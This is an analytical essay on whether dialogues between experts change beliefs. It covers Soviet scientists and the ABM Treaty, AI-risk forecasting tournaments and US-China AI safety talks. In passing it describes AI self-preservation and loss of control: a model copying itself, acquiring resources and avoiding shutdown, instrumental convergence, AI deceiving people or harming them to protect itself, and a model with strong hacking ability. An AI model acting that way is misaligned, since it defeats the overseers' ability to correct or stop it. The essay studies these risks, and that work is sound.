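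Some evidence supports the simpler reading, that he was persuaded. Accounts of his views vary, but two American scientists who met him before and after the change thought that informal meetings in between had made him more sympathetic. Doty, Kaysen and the chemist George Kistiakowsky also travelled to Moscow to discuss the subject with leading Soviet scientists, as Gell-Mann recalls in *A meeting in Moscow*. But there was no sign that the Soviet establishment had been persuaded by the summer, and in November 1964 the Soviet Union for the first time paraded what looked like an ABM system.

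### Artsimovich and the others

Western accounts usually name one other Soviet scientist, Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had helped bring their government round to the American position after the conversations of 1964. In 2007 Spencer, a sociologist and long-standing member of Canadian Pugwash, also counted both men among the opponents of ABM systems. These accounts give Artsimovich's eventual position but no earlier remark like Millionshchikov's at breakfast, so it is harder to tell how far he had moved, or whether he had always had doubts about ABM systems.

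By 1967 Soviet participants were disagreeing openly. Evangelista describes a conference that year at which a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABM systems and a Soviet military official argued against it. The disagreement came to the attention of political leaders. Soviet participants usually had good reason not to contradict one another in front of foreigners, so a scientist who did was probably saying what he thought.

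Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* reports that Soviet scientists later acknowledged the Americans' influence. In 1983, after Ronald Reagan announced a new American missile defence programme, a group of Soviet academicians wrote to American scientists, recalling that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. The academicians had a reason to flatter their readers, since they hoped American scientists would oppose Reagan's programme. They also dated the persuasion several years later than Gell-Mann did, though both dates could be right if Millionshchikov was persuaded early and his colleagues followed.

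The Soviet document closest to the events is a draft report that Millionshchikov prepared for the Academy's leadership, dated 24 September 1972, four months after the two countries signed the ABM Treaty. According to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), he listed six agreements, including this treaty, that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, but he was trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash.

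Most of the remaining evidence comes from Westerners' recollections. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites interviews with Ruina in 1988, the Pugwash leader Joseph Rotblat in 1990 and Doty in 1993. All three were recalling a success of their own from more than twenty years earlier.

It is very likely that at least a few senior Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence, and that talking to Americans was an important reason. Soviet and American witnesses with different motives agree on the main point. Unlike most recollections of a dialogue, Millionshchikov's two remarks were made a few months apart about the same paper. This evidence is still weaker than private surveys before and after each meeting would have been.

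### From the scientists to the treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile launchers. The two governments reduced the limit to one site each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The popular claim that Pugwash led to the treaty combines several smaller claims, and some have much more support than others.

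| Claim about the dialogues | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They generated new policy ideas | None | The Americans arrived with the argument already worked out |
| They changed Soviet scientists' policy preferences | Strong | Millionshchikov's reversal, and witnesses from both countries |
| Those preferences would not have changed otherwise | Weak | Other contacts were rare, but some Soviet citizens who never attended agreed |
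| The scientists brought their government round | Weak | They could reach the leaders, but little record of their advice survives |
| They built trust between the scientists | Strong | The same people kept meeting and shared some aims |
| They helped find terms both governments could accept | Weak | The scientists backed limits that both governments later signed, perhaps for other reasons |

Adler traces the ideas to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted. Many of its members had changed their own minds through technical work in the United States. Jerome Wiesner, for example, had directed the staff of a government study of American defences, which convinced him that no feasible defence could protect the population as long as the Soviet Union kept matching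 American efforts. The American government eventually adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiating, and they spread to the Soviet Union. In Adler's account, the meetings between American and Soviet scientists helped to spread an argument that Americans had already developed among themselves, rather than leading the two sides to discover something new together.

Kubbig gives the meetings more credit. He concludes that the Americans brought about a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position on missile defence, and that Pugwash and the study group did much to lay the intellectual and political foundations for the treaty. He also acknowledges that Pugwash had limits. Adler and Kubbig could both be right, since Adler is mainly explaining where an idea came from and Kubbig how it spread. They leave open whether the idea would have reached the Soviet leadership without the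 meetings.

Evangelista thinks the scientists were decisive. He bases this on their access to Soviet leaders and the timing of their arguments. A small group around the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, made the decisions that led to the treaty. Scientists from Pugwash had personal and institutional connections to this group, whose members respected them. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group in December 1967. The leaders came to understand the strategic argument against ABM systems in the same years that the scientists were making it.

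Historians have found very little evidence that Soviet scientists directly urged their leaders to limit ABM systems. Because Soviet policymaking was so secretive, this should not count heavily against Evangelista, but he has to infer the most important step. The Soviet government did use the strategic argument in public and in private messages to Washington. Its leaders could have believed the argument, or they could have learned to use it to tell Americans they were ready to negotiate.

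Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument even if it convinced no Soviet scientists. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the American physicist Richard Garwin recalls that the Soviet members sometimes left study group sessions in Moscow while the Americans went on talking to one another. A Soviet colleague assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

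### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may simply have stopped believing that missile defence would work. Timerbaev describes an older colleague at the foreign ministry who was among the first there to take an interest in limiting ABM systems. This official knew that it was virtually impossible to defend the whole country effectively, or even part of it, and that trying would only provoke the other side into adding offensive weapons. This is most of the argument that the American scientists made. He may have absorbed it from them, or he may have worked it out from the difficulties of the Moscow system, since Soviet engineers could see for themselves that their tests had failed.

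Reading may also have changed Soviet scientists' minds. American scientists and strategists published a great deal about missile defence, and Soviet specialists followed the debate. Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash turned against ABM systems through this reading and their own thinking. The physicist Andrei Sakharov also opposed ABM systems, and Spencer notes that he could not attend a Pugwash meeting until after 1986. But he is only one case, and a poor comparison because he was far more independent than most of his colleagues. A loyal academician would probably have been harder to persuade with an American magazine article, which explained why ABM systems were bad for the United States. In person, he could ask why they were bad for the Soviet Union and return with objections a few months later.

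The Soviet leaders also badly wanted some kind of agreement with Washington. Adler lists several motives besides the strategic argument. The leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in the technological race, and they had seen that missiles with several independently aimed warheads were coming. They also wanted recognition as an equal power, better relations with the West, and savings that could go to the civilian economy. These motives help explain why the Soviet Union signed an arms treaty, but not why it accepted such tight limits on defences.

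Why Brezhnev and Kosygin agreed to limit missile defences therefore depends largely on what they thought of the technology by the end of the 1960s. If they believed it was hopeless, they gave up little by limiting it to get the agreement they wanted, and they could have signed without caring whether ABM systems encouraged a first strike. If they still had hopes for it, as Evangelista thinks, wanting an agreement was probably not enough, and something must have convinced them that defences were dangerous. The surviving evidence does not show which they believed.

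Soviet leaders also heard the argument against missile defence from American officials, so the scientists may not have been the ones who persuaded them. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the argument to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in person at Glassboro in 1967, and American negotiators later repeated it. But Soviet leaders had more reason to trust their own academicians than the head of the Pentagon, which suggests that the scientists had some influence. They probably made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty somewhat more likely, though other considerations were already pushing the Soviet government towards it.

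The treaty also required a change of position in Washington, where public opposition mattered more than any dialogue. According to von Hippel, the US Army planned to station nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents objected. Congress then began to listen to scientists who had criticised the system for years. Richard Nixon eventually traded the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

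### Influence in one direction

Spencer concludes that during the Cold War, Western participants in Pugwash influenced Eastern ones more than the reverse. She attributes this to their different political systems. In the Soviet Union, a few scientists favoured by the leadership could influence policy, but no independent peace movement could. In the West, mass movements had more political power than scientists did.

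The events of the 1980s fit her explanation. By then, the two governments had swapped positions on missile defence, as the former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. The United States wanted to test defences in space, while the Soviet Union wanted to confine such work to laboratories. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, partly to reverse the earlier roles and persuade Washington through American colleagues. Its members published a book showing how cheap countermeasures could defeat space-based weapons. Von Hippel, who worked with them, judged their direct effect on the American debate negligible. They had more success at home, where they helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev not to build a matching system.

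Access to the leadership may have mattered more than freedom to speak. Evangelista found that after 1989, when Soviet political institutions began to open up, people promoting disarmament across borders faced fewer constraints but had less success getting their policies adopted. Before then, a few well-placed people could reach the handful of leaders who made the decisions. That access became less useful as power spread to more people.

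These conditions may not hold between the United States and China. Evangelista points out that unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, whereas contact between Americans and Chinese is extensive, so meetings between scientists are less special now. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had. If they do not, American scientists could fully persuade them without affecting policy.

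Historians have studied this case closely because a treaty followed, so it is also a biased sample. It can show how a dialogue might change a scientist's mind and perhaps a government's policy, but not how often that happens. A detailed history of one successful series of meetings would read much the same whether one series in fifty succeeded or half of them did. Pugwash's own record is a reason for some caution. In 1972, Millionshchikov credited it with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. Spencer finds abundant evidence that Pugwash influenced that treaty, but knows of no independent proof for most of the others.

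## What shifts experts' beliefs about AI risk

Researchers have asked people who disagree about AI risk to put a number on their opinions before and after weeks or months of argument. Most people's numbers changed little. Nobody asked Millionshchikov for a similar estimate of his opinion of missile defence before he met the Americans.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The organisers gave both groups incentives to share their most persuasive arguments during four months of discussion.

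The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Few participants will ever have to answer for a forecast about 2100, whereas they would soon find out if they were wrong about next year. As evidence, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

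This evidence is mainly about the worried participants, so it doesn't explain why the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade. Extreme forecasts can also be right. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress across four measures, with the superforecasters giving what actually happened an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. But participants who did better on the 38 questions with known answers were neither more nor less worried about the long run, so these results don't show whom to believe about 2100.

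Critics of the tournament argued that beliefs didn't shift because many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI in any depth, and because participants had dozens of other questions to answer.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate between 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

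The sceptics began by reading essays that made the case for concern, and most later asked questions of AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with an opponent, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum became combative. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

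| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus 1 correcting a typo | 0 |
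| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

Each group's median estimate moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'. The sceptics were not more worried as a group after eighty hours of reading and argument. Their median rose but their mean fell, and nearly as many of them lowered their estimates as raised them.

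The concerned group became less worried, but little of the change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing a catastrophe of the kind defined, and the last gave no reason. By their own accounts, the debate might explain at most three of the six changes. Such accounts are unreliable, and the institute had no comparison group.

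### What discussion can settle

At the end of the debate, each group could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have put them. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, but Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement.

The debate showed that the word "sceptic" was misleading. One sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important intellectual work.

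At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The two groups had been nearly this close all along, but nobody thought to ask this question until they had spent weeks in discussion.

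*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements about AI risk by whether they rest on definitions, facts, causes or morals. Discussion can settle disagreements about definitions fairly quickly, as Shanahan's group found when its members wrote down what they meant by autonomous weapons. Definitions accounted for only a small part of the disagreement in the 2023 debate. When the institute replaced "existential catastrophe" with the death of 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

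Participants can look up how many species people have wiped out, but not what an AI far more capable than humans would do, so on that question they have to rely on their general expectations about the world. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

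The groups also differed over how far to trust institutions. Sceptics expected developers and governments to notice dangers and adopt adequate safeguards. Some of the concerned participants thought the leading laboratories were reckless and would remain reckless under commercial pressure. Neither side could give the other much new evidence about this on a video call. Three of the concerned participants did become more trusting during those two months, after they saw politicians begin to act.

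### Arguments put to machine-learning researchers

Superforecasters may be unusually stubborn about speculative arguments, so it is useful to know how people who build AI respond to them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

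One text, by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the difficulty of making AI pursue human aims. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid account of the near future. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. A news article that did not mention existential risk served as the comparison. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. One complained that a reading had extrapolated naively from a graph. Overall, respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance.

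Each text took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is weak evidence that arguments don't change researchers' views, and somewhat stronger evidence that a short reading doesn't change them greatly.

Field also found that many researchers did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Researchers who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety,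 which would produce the same correlation. The sceptics in the 2023 debate spent two months learning these ideas and remained sceptical.

Kestin and Soares found that experts at the Harvard book talk were also harder to persuade than newcomers. A newcomer may be hearing a good argument for the first time, but a specialist has usually weighed it already, so hearing it again from a foreign colleague shouldn't make much difference.

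### Why a test can do more than an argument

The 2023 participants suggested many questions that might change their minds by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance. If it happened, though, the median sceptic expected to raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Eight weeks of argument had raised the sceptics' estimate by a fifth.

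Demonstrations can change a sceptic's estimate of AI risk more than arguments do, partly because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI will cause a catastrophe only if it becomes able to evade human control, then tries to, and then overcomes every defence. If the sceptic gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An opponent can argue about all three steps for weeks without changing these numbers much. A convincing demonstration that AI can evade human control raises the first probability to nearly 100% and the overall risk to about 1%, even if the sceptic doesn't change the other two estimates.

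Test results also persuade people who distrust long chains of reasoning, as most of the sceptics did. If both sides say in advance what each result would mean, it is harder for the side that was wrong to explain the result away. The Soviet engineers who watched their own missile interceptors fail had this kind of evidence, which no American could have given them in conversation.

Biologists gave similar answers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Respondents didn't expect AI to match such a team until 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting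 Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

These figures are people's predictions of how they would react, and real reactions may be smaller. Experts can also accept a result and still disagree about what it means. METR (2025) reports that significant disagreement remains over what follows when AI does well on tests of its ability to do AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into the same problem with a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Such a trial can measure the help accurately, but the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that how much the help matters for biosecurity depends on factors the trial did not cover.

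A single test also can't be expected to close a large gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics expected the test to find nothing, and that result would hardly change their views. The two groups also tended to want different evidence. Sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seized power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe. A test that convinces Americans might therefore not convince Chinese experts, or the reverse.

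### When the other side is a rival state

Participants in these experiments did not have to defend a change of mind to a government ministry, and the institute's report on the 2023 debate identifies them only by aliases. Participants in a US–China dialogue have more reason to keep a new opinion to themselves, and perhaps to avoid forming one. The institute also divided people by their views about AI, not by nationality. A brief search found no comparable experiment with Chinese researchers, though one may exist.

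On the other hand, American and Chinese experts are more likely to have misunderstood each other than the forecasters were, since the forecasters shared a language and could read one another's arguments at any time. Discussion is good at correcting misunderstandings, so a US–China dialogue could greatly change participants' beliefs about the other side while barely changing their estimates of the risk.

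Some differences between the two countries may be as hard to shift as those between the two groups of forecasters. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published as the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, reports a disagreement between two American specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese experts had long been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He suggested, as a "half-baked" idea, that China does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists in the way the United States does. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, disagreed because he regards the Chinese leadership as obsessed with worst cases. He thought the difference came from assumptions about how much AI adds to people's existing ability to make weapons.

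The virology result is the kind of evidence that could change Chinese experts' minds if Gewirtz is right. But if Sheehan is right, they could fully accept the result and still not worry much, because they see no terrorist who wants to attack China.

The 2023 debate suggests another obstacle. The sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if they did and at 0.02% if they did not. The concerned group gave similar weight to respected safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. A Chinese scientist may likewise learn more from one colleague in Beijing who changed their mind than from ten Americans who have always been worried.

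### Mythos and the case for events

If arguments change experts' minds so little and evidence changes them more, then shifts in belief that coincide with meetings may be caused by new AI models instead. Recent surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute give this some support. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 who replied both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

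The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Participants answered a survey rather than debating each other, so rapid progress in AI is a more likely cause than persuasion. However, 74% of people stayed within a point of their first answer, and 11% lowered their answer by more than a point. The question was also about AI's importance rather than its risk, and someone can expect a technology to be as important as agriculture without expecting it to cause deaths.

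The second survey coincided with the clearest recent example of an event that seems to have changed minds. In April 2026 Anthropic began briefing officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Singer wrote a month later that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. According to Gewirtz, senior members of the Trump administration who had openly mocked AI safety began to take it more seriously after the briefings because the danger was no longer conjecture. Gewirtz served under Biden, so he was describing the administration from outside. But a dialogue with China is unlikely to explain the change, since the administration had not wanted one.

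Chinese reactions are less clear. Some people told Sheehan that officials thought Mythos was just another cyber problem they already knew how to handle, while others said officials seemed "pretty shook". He did not yet know what the Communist Party's leadership had concluded.

Mythos cannot explain the earlier growth of Chinese concern. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In 2020, before ChatGPT and before the International Dialogues on AI Safety began, Fang Bingxing of Guangzhou University wrote that AI systems might come to harm people to protect themselves. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee told developers to be cautious about models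 that could deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection shows that the concern existed but not how common it was. They describe the scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority.

By 2025 the concern had reached official plans. Sheehan compared two versions of an AI safety framework from bodies under China's internet regulator. The 2024 version said very little about misuse or loss of control, and the 2025 version said more about both. When he asked people involved about the change, they said the subject was on the agenda but they had not yet decided what they thought about it.

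Sheehan attributes the change largely to the technology and partly to groups within China that brought the issue to the leadership. He doesn't mention foreign dialogues as a cause, but they could have influenced those groups. Zhang, for example, signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024. He might have learned something there that he passed on in Beijing, or he might have attended because he was already worried.

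Gewirtz's account of the Biden years is just as ambiguous. Beijing at first refused to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda and later agreed, "whether we wore them down or won them over". He adds that the Chinese government had realised it had little to lose by agreeing, so it could have agreed without believing in the risk.

### Telling the two causes apart

The content of a new belief can suggest what caused it. Mythos gave people a reason to worry about hacking, but not specifically about one country mistaking another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an article of 12 May 2026 in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua raised both dangers. The second danger is the lesson of the Green-Land exercise, and Tsinghua takes part in the dialogue with Brookings. Such dialogues would be a plausible cause if Chinese experts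 who attended them raised this danger much more often than similar experts who did not, but only after attending. One article is not enough to show this, because Xiao could have read about the danger anywhere.

A text often points to both causes. A day later, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, published an essay, also in that newsletter, warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It cited as evidence the Mythos model and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries. The report may have led the think tank to see Mythos as more than a problem for banks and software companies, and Mythos may have led it to pay more attention to the report.

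Organisers could better separate a meeting's effect from other causes of changed beliefs by randomly assigning 20 of 40 experts to meet in March and the other 20 in September. Suppose that in February both groups put the chance of a disastrous AI-enabled cyberattack within two years at 10%. If by May the March group's estimate has risen to 12% and the September group's is still 10%, that suggests the meeting added two percentage points.

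In June a laboratory releases a model as startling as Mythos. By July, the model alone has raised the estimate of the group that has not yet met by eight points, to 18%. The March group's estimate has risen by 12 points, to 24%, so the meeting seems to have made its participants respond more strongly to the same news. If so, a survey on the last day in March would have missed most of the meeting's effect. Groups of 20 are too small to settle the matter, so organisers would have to combine results from several series. They would also have to start surveying participants in February, before anyone knew about the June model.

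## Who is invited

Dialogue organisers would most like to invite people who are undecided, influential and free to speak, but few people are all three. Experts who already fear advanced AI accept readily and make a meeting pleasant, but they have little left to learn there about the danger. Firm opponents may decline, or attend without listening. The people a government trusts most usually work for it or depend on it, so they have to be careful what they say.

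Bertrand Russell ran into this last problem in October 1956, while trying to bring Soviet scientists to what became the first Pugwash conference. In a Welsh village he met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who sometimes reported on his foreign trips directly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Russell asked what he thought of the uprising that had just begun in Hungary. Topchiev replied that it was hard to say, because the village had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, found the exchange in Topchiev's notes.

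### Influential people who hold no office

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran problem-solving workshops for more than 25 years, many of them with Israelis and Palestinians. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (1976), he and Stephen Cohen considered whether the conditions that help participants change their views might conflict with those that help those changes influence policy. Serving officials can act on a new idea, but they have a position to defend, and the other side may treat their passing remarks as offers. Students are freer to change their minds but have little influence on policy.

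Kelman compromised by inviting politically influential people who held no office, such as former officials, journalists and scholars whom ministers read. Kelman (1998) explains in *Interactive Problem Solving* that nothing said at his workshops committed anyone. People who cannot bind their government can explore an idea without conceding it. He also looked for people near the political centre of their societies, because colleagues at home would find them harder to dismiss.

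To affect policy, a participant has to attend, change their mind, and then be listened to at home. The best candidate can therefore be a compromise between these three requirements.

| Candidate | Comes | Changes their mind if present | Gets a hearing if changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist who already agrees | 90% | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Firm opponent | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Serving official | 20% | 5% | 80% | 0.8% |
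| Undecided former official | 60% | 20% | 40% | 4.8% |

The former official has the best score in only one of the first three columns but by far the highest combined chance, because the chances multiply and each of the others has at least one very low number. Organisers who care only about belief change can ignore the third column, which makes the former official's lead even larger.

Kelman's rule works less well where people outside government still answer to the state. Topchiev left his post as deputy minister in 1949, so in 1956 he might have qualified as an influential person outside government. A retired Chinese diplomat or a university dean in Beijing may be in a similar position today. American organisers may be wrong to assume that a Chinese guest who has left a ministry is free to speak.

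### Technical experts and diplomats

At the official US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024, the two delegations had different specialities. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Geopolitechs gives a fuller account of the delegations that makes the contrast less stark. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although the ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI. But the delegation also included people from the internet regulator, the economic planning agency, and the ministries responsible for science and for industry. The American side was not purely technical, since the White House National Security Council and the State Department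 led it. The delegations' leaders probably differed more in their aims. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, while Washington seems to have treated it mainly as a professional exchange about AI.

Unofficial meetings have the same problem. The former international lawyer who wrote the Geopolitechs article had attended several in the months before Geneva. The Americans wanted to know whether China took existential risks seriously, while most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and how far American restrictions would go. If organisers let each side pick its own delegation for a meeting on "AI safety", they may get two groups of well-informed people with little to say to each other. Organisers could instead agree on a narrow question, such as how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and then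 ask each side for people who have worked on it.

Inviting perfectly matched specialists may be the wrong choice if the aim is to change estimates of risk. Specialists changed their views little at the Harvard book talk and in the 2023 forecasting debate, while newcomers at Harvard changed theirs a good deal. A Chinese foreign-policy scholar who has never watched a model test therefore has more to learn than a computer scientist who has tested dozens of models. Inviting both might make sense, so that the specialists can explain the evidence to people who have not yet made up their minds.

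Scientists also don't always give their own scientific judgment. Before the second Pugwash conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of instructions, some of which concerned physics and biology. The delegates were to maintain that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger to health, and to stress the cancers and genetic damage that weapons tests might cause. An American who heard a Soviet biologist say these things could not have known how much of it the biologist believed.

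The founders of Pugwash liked to say that scientists shared a common language and could set their nationality aside in discussion. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call these claims indispensable myths. The myths helped bring people together and gave them a reason to trust one another, but participants still postured along national lines throughout.

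### Seniority and closeness to government

The Soviet Communist Party's leadership approved the Soviet delegation to the first Pugwash conference, in 1957. It consisted of three scientists from the Academy and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was officially Topchiev's translator but also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Pavlichenko became a regular participant, and in 1960 the international committee that ran Pugwash agreed that he should take over the conference's secretarial work.

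When Topchiev got home in 1957, he told the Academy's leaders that the scientists had disagreed fiercely about politics, especially with the Americans, but that scientists of different convictions could find a common language. Lüscher points out that he needed to say both. Reporting the disagreements assured his superiors that he had conceded nothing, and reporting the common language gave them a reason to let him go again. A delegate in this position would probably have written much the same report whether or not the Americans had persuaded him of anything.

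But Topchiev could also take proposals to the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport, the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. By June, Topchiev had put the idea to Khrushchev with the support of the minister in charge of the Soviet atomic programme and its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. A more independent scientist might have spoken more frankly to Szilard but would have had no way to reach Khrushchev.

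The Americans had the opposite difficulty. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist and one of the leading American organisers, wrote in 1959 that Pugwash was trying to do two things that needed different people. It could rouse the world's scientists and public opinion without worrying about whether it looked respectable, but it could pass messages between governments only if its participants were people the establishment trusted. He wanted NATO's scientific adviser and a strategist from the RAND Corporation, and thought the private meetings could manage without campaigners like the chemist Linus Pauling.

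The Pugwash organisers postponed a conference planned for Moscow in April 1960 because too few suitable Americans had accepted (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*). They were looking for "people favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well". Because guests had to be favourable already, the list was shorter and there was less room for anyone to change their mind.

That summer several Americans who had accepted pulled out, and the organisers postponed the conference again, until after the presidential election. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee that American scientists feared attacks at home if they went to Moscow during the campaign. Wiesner had already been to two Pugwash conferences and was willing to go to this one. A few months later he became President Kennedy's science adviser. Organisers may do better to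 invite people who are likely to gain influence than to wait until they have it, when they will be busier and more guarded.

There is less evidence about the effect of seniority than about the effect of access. Senior scientists attract attention and can get meetings with ministers, but they have often defended a view in public for decades. Younger researchers have less to retract and are more likely to have run the latest tests themselves. The signatories of statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety include a doctoral student from Zurich and winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Nobody has published a comparison of how much senior and younger participants learned.

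### Doubters within each delegation

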